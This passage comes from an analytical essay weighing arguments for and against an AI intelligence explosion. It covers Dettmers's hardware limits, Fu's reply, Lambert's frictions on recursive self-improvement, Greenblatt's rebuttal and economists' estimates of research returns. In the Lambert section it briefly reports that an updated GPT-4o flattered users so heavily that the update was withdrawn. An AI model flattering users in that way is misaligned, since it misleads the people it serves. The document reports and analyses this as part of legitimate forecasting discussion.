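The two sides narrowed their disagreement in November 2025. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with three members of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

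The *AI 2027* team conceded that until strong AGI exists, automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up "but not dramatically so". Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They don't expect a laboratory to build it by scaling up language models, because they think it requires a feedback loop with the real world. The *AI 2027* team expects strong AGI to follow from fully automated research, and gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

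In the statement, which the magazine Asterisk published, both sides also said AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, so GPT-6 Astra's high scores on that test in 2026 don't refute either view. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks doubtful, since by September 2026, as Walsh acknowledged, AI had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof without experiments in the outside world, so this result doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about real-world feedback.

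All of them agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and wanted companies to tell the public what their latest systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted this even though they expect a shortage of real-world data to hold back recursive self-improvement.

In early 2026 their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, covered legal services and the reliability of AI agents. In February they announced a paper that measures the gap between what agents can do and how dependably they do it. This gap is a serious obstacle for a law firm that needs every document to be right, but it matters less to a laboratory that can test many attempts automatically and keep the best one.

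## Tim Dettmers on the physical limits of computation, 2025

Tim Dettmers thinks the physical limits of chips will slow AI down, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected hospitals, companies and governments to do so. Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, known for his work on quantization, which means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it needs less memory. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from 10 December 2025, he argued that computing hardware is close to its limits and that superintelligence is "a fantasy".

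Dettmers thinks AI is useful. In an essay a month later, he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90 per cent of all code and text, and that an AI model had produced over 95 per cent of the essay's text from his dictation.

### An AGI that has to do physical work

Dettmers complains that people who predict AGI leave physical tasks out of their definition. He defines "true AGI" as able to do everything people can, including physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. He doesn't expect general-purpose robots to take over that work, because factories already have specialised machines that are faster and more precise, and data about the physical world costs too much to collect. Nobody has built a robot that can stitch sleeves to a T-shirt, but he sees little money in solving the problem. He also doubts that he needs a robot to unload his dishwasher, since he can do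 it himself in two minutes.

Most of these are reasons nobody would pay for such robots, and they don't show that the robots can't exist. Dettmers's definition of AGI also excludes a system that could do all the work of AI researchers but couldn't fold laundry. That system matters most to Good's argument, because it could design its own successor. So the argument about robots supports the essay's title but not Dettmers's rejection of superintelligence. His arguments about chips and diminishing returns don't depend on the definition and would apply equally to a system that worked only on computers.

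### Why moving data costs more than computing

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Smaller transistors make the multiplication more efficient, but the processor still has to move the numbers, and Dettmers writes that the resources this takes rise with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, which stores data on the chip itself. Processors have several levels of cache, all made with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because they are further from the part that computes. He thinks engineers could easily build a chip that does ten billion billion operations a second, but couldn't keep it supplied with data.

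Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in 8 bits, so the whole model fills 100 gigabytes. If the memory can deliver 5 terabytes a second, reading every parameter once takes a fiftieth of a second. A model that needs all its parameters for each word can therefore write at most 50 words a second for one user, even if the arithmetic takes no time. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would double the limit to 100. The chip could also answer many users at once, reading each parameter once for all of them, which helps make large models cheapest to run for a company with many users. Dettmers adds that an efficient installation needs enough GPUs to keep computing while data moves between them, and only a large user base keeps all of them busy.

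Measurements support Dettmers on memory. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. GPUs (graphics processing units) train and run most AI models, and NVIDIA is the leading maker. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, arithmetic becomes about 127 times faster in a decade and bandwidth grows about eightfold.

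### Whether GPUs stopped improving in 2018

Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018 and that manufacturers have since added only "one-off features that exhaust quickly". The table lists the six features he names, with dates from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

| Feature | What it does | NVIDIA introduced it in |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | Halves the size of each number compared with 32-bit | 2016 |
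| High-bandwidth memory | Gives the chip a much wider connection to its memory | 2016 |
| Tensor Cores | Multiply small blocks of numbers in one step | 2017 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Halves the size of each number again | After 2017, in later Tensor Cores |
| Tensor Memory Accelerator | Moves data while the chip goes on computing | 2022 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | Halves the size of each number once more | 2024 |

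Three of the six arrived before 2018, so they can't explain how GPUs kept improving after a peak in that year. But Dettmers has good reason to say that the gains from lower precision will run out, since four bits can be halved only twice before reaching a single bit. In his own research he worked out which low-precision formats suit a model best, and he says NVIDIA built the findings into its 2024 chips. He left the field that year, partly because he saw diminishing returns. Del Sozzo and colleagues also find it implausible that such gains could continue, and they criticise NVIDIA's estimates of progress for comparing 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones.

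Their figure of 1.43 years avoids that problem because it keeps the precision fixed at 16 bits. They also found that release prices doubled every five years, so 16-bit performance per dollar doubled about every two years. NVIDIA had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so much of this growth must have come after 2018, although the Tensor Cores introduced in 2017 contributed. This is strong evidence against a peak in 2018.

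By the same calculation, memory bandwidth per dollar doubles only about every ten years. Dettmers's claim that GPUs "no longer improve" is therefore much closer to the truth for tasks that spend most of their time waiting for memory.

### One or two more years of scaling

Dettmers accepts that scaling, or training models with more computing power, improves them, but he objects that each equal gain in performance takes several times as much computing as the last. He argues that roughly linear spending was enough for linear gains while GPUs were improving exponentially, but that spending has to grow exponentially now that they aren't. He estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" before it became physically infeasible.

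Suppose each gain takes ten times as much computing as the one before. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, a company with a fixed budget can afford the next gain after six or seven years. If chips stop improving, a company that spent $1 billion on one gain has to spend $10 billion on the next, then $100 billion, then $1 trillion. Exponential costs can therefore end scaling within a few steps, but this limit is financial, and the essay has no calculation that leads to its figure of one or two years.

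Developers were also buying far more chips even as the chips improved. In a set of slides titled *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the Stanford computer architect Hennessy (2026) puts the growth in demand for computing at fourfold a year, about twice the growth rate of GPUs. So the earlier period of roughly linear costs was less clear-cut than Dettmers describes.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, an earlier forecast, estimated that data centre campuses with 1 to 5 gigawatts of power could support training runs between 500 and 15,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It named electricity and chip production as constraints, but said that anyone willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power with three to five years' planning.

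### Which kind of limit he shows

Dettmers gives good reasons to think that one type of chip is running out of easy improvements, and weaker reasons to think that budgets will soon run out too. He does not derive an absolute physical limit, such as the speed of light, which Walsh had in mind. Such a limit would hold for any computer, regardless of its materials or budget.

His comparison with biology has the same gap. He argues that human intelligence is at a physical boundary because a pregnant woman couldn't absorb enough energy to feed her own brain and a larger fetal brain. That limit on digestion may well constrain human brains, but a data centre can draw more power from the grid.

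Brains are evidence that physics allows much better computers. Years earlier, as a PhD student, Dettmers wrote in a forum comment under the username tim_dettmers that the brain runs on about 20 watts and packs computation many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever design. He explained that silicon built that densely would overheat and that manufacturers couldn't make it reliably. These obstacles are serious, but they come from silicon and the ways people know of working with it.

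Other forecasters put the ceiling far higher. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra that the price of computing will level off at about a millionth of its 2020 level. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, that would take about 40 years. Cotra's figure is also an estimate rather than a law of physics, but someone who accepts a ceiling can still disagree widely with Dettmers about when it starts to matter.

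### The argument against superintelligence

Dettmers has a second argument, which would hold even if chips kept improving. He thinks that in every field "linear progress needs exponential resources". Physical resources interfere with one another as they accumulate, and new ideas overlap with old ones, so most new ideas are refinements. He mentions unnamed studies, the rising cost of particle physics experiments, and a leading theoretical physicist who told him that all work in his subject was either incremental refinement or made-up problems. A superintelligence might use resources better than people do, but the same rule would apply to it. He concludes that it would fill gaps in capability without extending the frontier.

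The rule has some support, since Bloom and colleagues found that chip makers needed ever more researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. But the rule covers only the resources each improvement requires, and an intelligence explosion also depends on how much each improvement adds to the system's ability to make the next one.

Dettmers's rule is compatible with progress that holds steady, speeds up or slows down, depending on how much each improvement raises the system's productivity. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes twice the effort of the one before. If each improvement doubles the system's productivity, every one takes a year. If each triples it, the second takes eight months, the third a little over five, and the infinite series takes three years in total. If each raises it by only 50%, every improvement takes a third longer than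 the last.

Dettmers's argument is stronger where the scarce resource is something a cleverer system can't produce by thinking, such as factories, electricity or chips. A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back automated research in the same way. Dettmers says that a superintelligence wouldn't speed up the development, manufacture, testing or integration of high-bandwidth memory. This is plausible for manufacturing, at least at first. But development is partly design work, and he doesn't explain why better designers wouldn't help.

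He also says that a superintelligence couldn't improve software much, because the transformer is already "close to physically optimal". He supports this by describing how transformers combine nearby and distant information, but he doesn't calculate how good any design could be.

Dettmers's own work shows how hard it is to tell filling a gap from extending the frontier. In 2024 he took a small model that could fix almost none of the software bugs in a standard test, SWE-bench, and raised its score to 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. He did it mostly by correcting function names the model had miscopied and adding closing tags it had omitted. These repairs filled a gap because a better model already existed, but would have extended the frontier if nobody had built one yet.

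### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered Dettmers within a week in *Yes, AGI Can Happen – A Computational Perspective*. Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, which sells computing services for AI. He specialises in kernels, the low-level programs that tell a GPU how to carry out a calculation. According to Together AI's summary of the essay, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and companies often use less than 10 per cent when they run finished models.

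By DeepSeek's published figures, Fu's first number is about right for V3 if the standard is the chips' peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for most of the work. The company trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in about 2.66 million GPU-hours, and the model uses 37 billion parameters to process each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each chip did about 340 trillion operations a second, which is 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak and 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak.

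Evidence about running finished models is less direct. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes how programmers took 26 days to make one AMD chip produce 110.5 times as much text with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without changing the hardware. They started from software that barely worked, and part of the gain came from switching to 4-bit numbers. The case shows that bad software can waste nearly all of a chip's capacity, but not that well-tuned systems waste as much.

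Fu's figures show that AI can get much more out of the chips it has, but the gain from using them fully is also a one-off. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would multiply useful computing by five, which is equal to a little over three years of progress at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic. Low utilisation also fits what Dettmers says about memory, since a chip waiting for data isn't computing. Better kernels can reduce the waiting by reusing data while it is on the chip, but they can't eliminate it.

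Together AI also reports that Fu called models a "lagging indicator", because the models in use in December 2025 had been trained on older chips and the results of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs were not yet visible. If so, Dettmers couldn't infer from a year of disappointing models that hardware had stopped producing gains.

The two men discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Fu said that AI agents could now help write GPU kernels, a task he called the "final boss" of programming. This matters more for an intelligence explosion than the utilisation figures, because faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, including the AI that writes the kernels. This feedback is a small example of the loop in Good's argument, though people still guide the work and the total gain can't exceed what the hardware allows.

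### The forecast at the end of 2026

Counting from the essay's publication, Dettmers's forecast implies that scaling will end between December 2026 and December 2027. He gave similar dates, "maybe 2026, maybe 2027", for the end of improvements in how engineers connect GPUs within racks and data centres. The later date hasn't passed, so progress during 2026 is consistent with his forecast.

Construction hasn't slowed. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expected 50 gigawatts to be added in 2027 alone. Epoch AI had thought a network of US data centres could devote at most 45 gigawatts to a single training run by 2030, although the new buildings will serve many customers and purposes. SemiAnalysis was less sure about 2028, and named a long freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk. A permit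 freeze could stop scaling on roughly Dettmers's schedule, but that would not be evidence about the physics of computation.

Models also kept improving. Dettmers had called the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive, but scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply in 2026. Larger training runs were perhaps not the reason. Dettmers thought research and software might overtake scale, and warned that expensive hardware would then become a liability for the companies that own it. That would be bad for their investors, but it would also make a hardware limit less likely to stop progress, since progress would need less hardware.

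## Nathan Lambert on friction in AI development, 2025 and 2026

Nathan Lambert bases his doubts on training language models, whereas Dettmers focuses mostly on the chips that run them. Lambert worked on Tülu 3, a family of openly published models from the Allen Institute for AI, and writes the newsletter Interconnects. More than the earlier critics, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development. He expects AI to speed up many parts of the work, but he thinks friction in the other parts will keep overall progress close to linear.

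### Lambert's reply to *AI 2027*

In *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects in April 2025, Lambert responded to the *AI 2027* scenario, in which coding agents mature into research agents and AI progress goes from twice its normal speed to 100 times. These figures include the time it takes to train models as well as to write code. Lambert called this progression very unlikely.

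Lambert began with the test scores that make progress look explosive. AI systems often go from failing a new test to nearly solving it within about 18 months. He explained that developers treat popular tests as training goals. They can't train on the test questions, but they can spend thousands to millions of dollars on new training data that looks practically identical. This is a good reason to distrust a steep rise in scores on any single test, but it doesn't show that progress is slow. A company that can train AI systems to master almost any skill within two years could also train them to do AI research.

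Lambert argued that the AI systems that most outperformed people had trained in a closed world, as AlphaGo did with Go. He doubted that AI research would work the same way. Some parts of building a language model have a simple score, such as the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but he didn't think those parts were holding research back.

Lambert thought data mattered more. Researchers look through data, form hunches and launch "yolo runs", risky training runs based largely on instinct. While working on Tülu 3, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. Developers can also easily spoil a model without noticing. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model flattered users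 so heavily that the company withdrew the update. Lambert doubted that AI supervisors could catch such a change in tone.

Lambert concluded that research could accelerate as *AI 2027* describes only if the only obstacles were inefficient computing and the difficulty of writing code. But his Tülu example can also support the other side, since more trials produce more lucky finds. Agents that tested thousands of small data sets might discover more such effects than people do, if each trial took little compute and someone measured the ability that happened to improve.

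### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments on Interconnects. He thinks a rapid intelligence explosion through better software alone is likely. He restated the argument of *AI 2027* in five steps:

1. Within a few years, AI may be able to do all the engineering in AI research. The scenario calls such a system a "superhuman coder".
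2. Superhuman coders would make AI research about five times as fast.
3. Without their help, people would need about five more years to build a "superhuman AI researcher", which can do every part of the research. With their help, it would take much less time.
4. A fifth of a company's computing power could run 200,000 copies of this researcher at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about eight million workers. Research would then go about 25 times as fast.
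5. The gains continue well beyond the human level.

Greenblatt said these figures were more aggressive than his own median view. For step 2, for example, he expected a factor of about three.

He saw no conflict between the scenario and Lambert's points about test scores and closed worlds. He also agreed that research is messy and that automating the engineering gives only a limited gain. But the 25-fold gain in step 4 comes from machines that do the messy work too, so the scenario does not require coding and inefficient computing to be the only bottlenecks, as Lambert claimed. This does not settle whether anyone can build such machines by training models on tasks that are easy to check.

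Greenblatt gave separate reasons to think so. Developers could reward a model when its research idea improves a small system, or train it to predict the results of experiments. He guessed that people working without AI help would need three to ten years for step 3, because the field had taken only about ten years to get from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, to GPT-4. He acknowledged that growth in computing power drove much of that progress, but he assumed fixed computing power in his guess, which weakens the comparison.

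Lambert had also argued that companies were too short of computing power to let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. Greenblatt called this "somewhat wild" if those researchers were making very fast progress. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling 9- to 40-fold a year, so faster progress would soon save more computing power than the research used. He conceded that companies' current spending was some evidence that returns were low, but thought returns might change once AI did all the research.

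Lambert answered that he and Greenblatt differed on "very low level assumptions". He rejected the fivefold gain in step 2 and said the rest followed from it. He wrote that gains in research speed come from computing power, not ability. Greenblatt wasn't sure what this meant, and wondered if Lambert thought even brilliant researchers working 100 times faster would make little difference. If so, Lambert disagrees with Yudkowsky, who expected faster thinking to speed up AI research greatly.

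They discussed the subject again at a conference that autumn. In Interconnects' *Thoughts on The Curve*, Lambert predicted that AI would fully automate research engineers in three to seven years, but didn't expect it to fully automate researchers within five to ten. Greenblatt summed up Lambert's view as better tools making up for the growing difficulty of scaling up computing power. Lambert thought this left out the growing complexity of leading models, which used to be just sets of weights but now also need tools, products and more complicated systems to run them. He expected this complexity to slow progress further.

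### Three conditions for recursive self-improvement

By March 2026 Lambert was describing coding assistants as superhuman and expecting at least a year of rapid progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he listed three conditions for recursive self-improvement:

1. **The loop is closed.** Models can keep improving themselves and producing further models.
2. **The loop amplifies itself.** Each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last.
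3. **The loop keeps its efficiency.** No added friction turns exponential growth into an S-shaped curve at an early stage.

Lambert expected all these assumptions to fail because of friction. He called the result "lossy self-improvement", in which models help build their successors, but adding more agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition.

These conditions are stricter than an intelligence explosion requires. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a weaker condition for progress that keeps accelerating with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose AI algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. The amount of further improvement that researchers make each year then changes by

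a + b × c per cent.

Here a is the direct effect of existing algorithmic gains on the yearly improvement, and it is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the models' capabilities by c per cent, and each 1 per cent gain in capabilities raises the yearly improvement by b per cent. Growth accelerates if a + bc is above 1, is exponential if it equals 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

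If a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the total is 1.12. Each step of the loop loses something, because b and c are both below 1, but growth still accelerates. If b drops to 0.6 because people can't keep up with their agents, the total falls to 0.94 and growth slows down. So growth in a lossy loop can accelerate or slow down, and people can still be part of the loop in either case. Lambert's frictions count against an explosion only if they are large enough to bring the total to 1 or below, and he didn't estimate their size.

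### Research with a single score

Lambert's first friction was that automated research suits narrow tasks. His example was autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets agents run experiments on GPUs to reduce a model's loss. Lambert expected agents to be good at this, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. He thought the best researchers stood out because they could make many ideas work together and track many measures at once.

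During Lambert's PhD, from 2017 to 2022, an earlier attempt at automation called AutoML drew great excitement. It used statistical methods to search for better model designs and settings, but it never changed his job. He expected language models to do more than AutoML had, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

His other example was PostTrainBench, a test of how much an AI system can improve an existing model through post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Lambert wrote that over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model has to keep its other abilities. He predicted that progress on the benchmark would quickly become distorted.

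Scores did rise quickly. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent in September 2025, and the best score when the benchmark came out in March 2026 was 23.2 per cent. By August, Locus, a system from the company Intology that used Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7 per cent. With more computing power, Locus also produced models that together beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, which people had post-trained, across the benchmark's tests. Intology said the benchmark's creators had verified the results and checked for cheating.

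This is more than Lambert's description of narrow optimisation suggests, because Locus had to do well on several tests. But Qwen3-1.7B is a small model, and the tests were known in advance. Lambert was writing about the final improvements to a large general model, where a change that helps with one task may harm another that nobody is measuring.

Lambert expected automation to move from engineering to basic research, with agents going from writing low-level code to choosing model designs. He saw no obvious stage after that. A further stage would require either thousands of agents working together or models that find new paradigms, comparable to the discovery that models do better if they reason for longer before answering.

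### Parallel agents and Amdahl's law

Lambert's second friction is that each additional agent contributes less. A researcher who starts using three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expected AI models to have the same problem managing other agents. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. He thought progress would ultimately depend on the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

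He illustrated this with Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for computers that use many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work. If that part becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes 5.3 times faster. If that part becomes 100 times faster, the whole becomes 9.2 times faster. Even if that part takes no time, the whole becomes only ten times faster, because the other 10 per cent takes as long as before.

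The law gives a fixed ceiling only if the remaining share is fixed. A reader of Interconnects asked Lambert whether the friction was permanent or "just today's bottleneck", and this question matters more than the formula. Suppose each generation of a model used to take 100 days of work, and AI now does 90 days' worth instantly. The table shows how much faster than 100 days each generation is if, with each generation, the other ten days stay the same, halve, or grow by a fifth.

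| Generation | Remainder stays the same | Remainder halves | Remainder grows by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 10 times | 20 times | 8.3 times |
| 3 | 10 times | 40 times | 6.9 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 80 times | 5.8 times |

Amdahl's law holds in all three columns. If the remainder keeps halving, infinitely many generations fit into 20 days, so the formula is compatible with an explosion. Greenblatt's argument is close to this case, because he expects AI to take over the remaining work too. Lambert's point about complexity is closer to the last column, because more complicated models may create new work that AI can't yet do. He quoted Paul Allen's complexity brake in support but had no measurements of how the remainder was changing.

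Faster thinking could also speed up the remainder without any more agents. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models new insights as having to come one after another, so extra agents don't help. But a system that thought 100 times faster than a person could do a year of this thinking in under four days. This would shorten the part of Lambert's remainder that consists of intuition, but it wouldn't shorten a training run.

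*AI 2027* allows for large losses from parallel work. If a company had 1,000 human researchers, the equivalent of eight million workers would be 8,000 times as much labour, but in the scenario research goes only 25 times as fast. Each doubling of labour would then make research about 28 per cent faster. Lambert therefore needs to show that the losses are even larger, or that they get worse as the number of agents grows.

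The economist Phil Trammell gives a reason to expect the second. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any given time only a limited number of researchers can work productively in parallel. Two teams that produce the same paper have contributed no more than one. He calls whatever raises this limit "parallelization technology", and his example is software that coordinates teams of agents. There are three possible outcomes once AI does all the research:

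- If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour, it changes nothing, and an explosion can happen as in the usual models.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

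Trammell agrees with Lambert that copies of today's models are too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers will eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, and he thinks automated research will probably still bring a technological explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when the extra agents start duplicating work. Such experiments could show how large Lambert's second friction is and whether better coordination reduces it.

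### Who allocates the computing power

The third friction is that people decide which projects get money and computing power. AI companies have to raise capital, earn revenue from their chips and pay for research, so research leaders must choose between competing projects. Lambert thought this would remain true however good the models became. He wrote that the local improvements agents were making in early 2026 used less than $1 million of resources a day, and he thought companies were unlikely to let AI models run experiments on their own with billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

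Lambert said this friction wasn't substantial. It is one of Chalmers's obstacles of manifestation, in which people choose not to proceed. Greenblatt's earlier reply also applies, because a company that saw automated research pay for itself would have a strong reason to give it more computing power. Human approval might slow the loop by days or weeks, which matters little if a training run takes months but much more if a generation takes only a few days.

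### What changed between the two essays

Lambert kept his main conclusion and much of his reasoning. In both essays he expected linear progress, quoted the complexity brake, doubted that doing well on a narrow metric leads to good research judgement, and thought companies would limit the computing power they gave to AI researchers. Both forecasts cover only the next few years, so neither essay rules out a later intelligence explosion.

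Lambert was much more impressed by the models in 2026. In the first essay he had said that AI would help with research, but that progress wouldn't obviously accelerate and might even be slowing down. In the second he said that agents were transforming research jobs and predicted "socially destabilizing" changes within a few years. He now gave more weight to the difficulty of coordinating many capable agents than to the limits of each one. This made his position less vulnerable to further improvements in coding, but more dependent on a large share of the work staying hard to speed up (the remainder in Amdahl's law).

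Lambert's 2026 essay left out some of his 2025 arguments. He no longer discussed how companies train for tests, or compared training agents for new fields with the slow progress of robotics. He also dropped his 2025 prediction that, if he was right, companies would use a falling share of their computing power for research and a rising share for serving customers. His example had been Meta, which used only 16,000 of its 400,000 GPUs to make Llama 3. That 4 per cent covers one model, not all of Meta's research.

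In 2025 Lambert saw no sign that language models would follow AlphaGo and become far better than people in a narrow field. In September 2026 he wrote in Interconnects that developers were making models that were superhuman at pursuing goals in mathematics and software engineering. He still thought the models had massive limitations in intuition and creativity, and that believers in recursive self-improvement underestimated human bottlenecks. He acknowledged that many of those believers had forecast AI's progress better than he had.

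He also thought an explosion would look like efficiency gains that build on one another and massively reduce the size and cost of models, which he said nobody had seen yet. But the 9- to 40-fold yearly fall in costs that Greenblatt had mentioned already builds on itself, since at the lower rate costs fall 81-fold in two years. To distinguish an explosion from steady exponential progress, researchers would have to find out whether the yearly fall is getting larger, and whether AI's contribution to the research is the cause.

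## What measurements of 2025 and 2026 show about returns and bottlenecks

Lambert expected friction to keep AI progress close to linear but didn't measure that friction, and Walsh, Chollet and Dettmers didn't measure how quickly AI research gets harder. Since 2025, economists and AI companies have tried to measure both. They have found AI doing more and more of the research, but no runaway acceleration. Their data are too poor to settle whether progress would accelerate that way if AI did all the research.

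### How fast research gets harder

Critics and proponents disagree about whether AI research gets harder faster than better AI can speed it up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, frames this question in terms of a single number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles each time the cumulative research effort behind it doubles. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except the hardware, and it doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful cognitive work.

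Once AI does all the research, doubling the software doubles the research labour. If the next doubling needs exactly twice the effort of the last, it takes just as long, so r is 1 and progress is exponential. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling needs less than twice the effort, and slows down if r is below 1, because each needs more than twice. In Bostrom's terms, r indicates whether optimization power grows faster than recalcitrance.

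Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI system that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware can run two such systems. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings need:

- **Slowing down.** Each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. Two systems take three months to write the next 6 papers, and four systems take four and a half months to write the 18 after that. Here r is about 0.6.
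- **Speeding up.** Each doubling needs one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. Here r is about 1.7, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

Research gets harder in both cases. The table shows five values of r, assuming that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Effort per doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first five doublings in days | Total days |
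|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 30, 61, 122, 243, 486 | 942 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | 106 |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 |

Chollet's linear progress is the top row, and his 2012 simulation gives the same value of r.

Five doublings make the software 32 times as good, a gain that Eth and Davidson compare very roughly to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software, hardware and spending combined. With an r of 0.7, these doublings take less than a year. So even if diminishing returns eventually slow progress, it could stay fast for about a year after AI takes over the research.

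### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work by comparing past improvements in software with the growth in human research effort. Epoch AI did this for image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers in the field to measure effort, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

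Epoch AI's central estimates of r for four other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Chess, which Felten had used as his model for machine design, is the only one of the five areas with a central estimate below 1. A preliminary analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole US economy corresponds to an r of about 0.3.

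These estimates contradict the view that research always gets harder too quickly for progress to accelerate. But some of the progress they attribute to researchers came from better hardware. Computers improved enormously over the same years, so researchers could run more experiments and look for easy discoveries at each new scale of computing. They would lose that second advantage if the supply of chips stopped growing. Eth and Davidson first guessed that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for research on fixed hardware. The lower end of that range corresponds to Chollet's linear progress, and the upper end to a fast explosion. They still thought a software-driven explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody acted to stop it.

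Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made a larger correction for hardware in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used growth rates from AI companies, with computing power growing about 3.7-fold a year, research staff about 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third, total input grew slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 1. But AI systems doing research with a fixed number of chips would increase only the labour, so the effective return would be about a third as large, far too low for acceleration.

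So the answer depends less on how quickly ideas run out than on how much past progress came from computing power. Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments to find out, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

r also needn't stay the same. In a later model, Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also took account of how far software is from its limits and how much researchers lose by working in parallel. A high r at the start would matter little if the limit were close.

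### Whether labour can replace computing power

Ho and Whitfill's correction assumes that extra labour always helps, though by less and less. A shortage of computing power could be less damaging than the correction implies, or much more. Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose research uses labour and computing power in equal measure, and AI multiplies the labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 1, it grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits how far research effort can grow, as in Amdahl's law.

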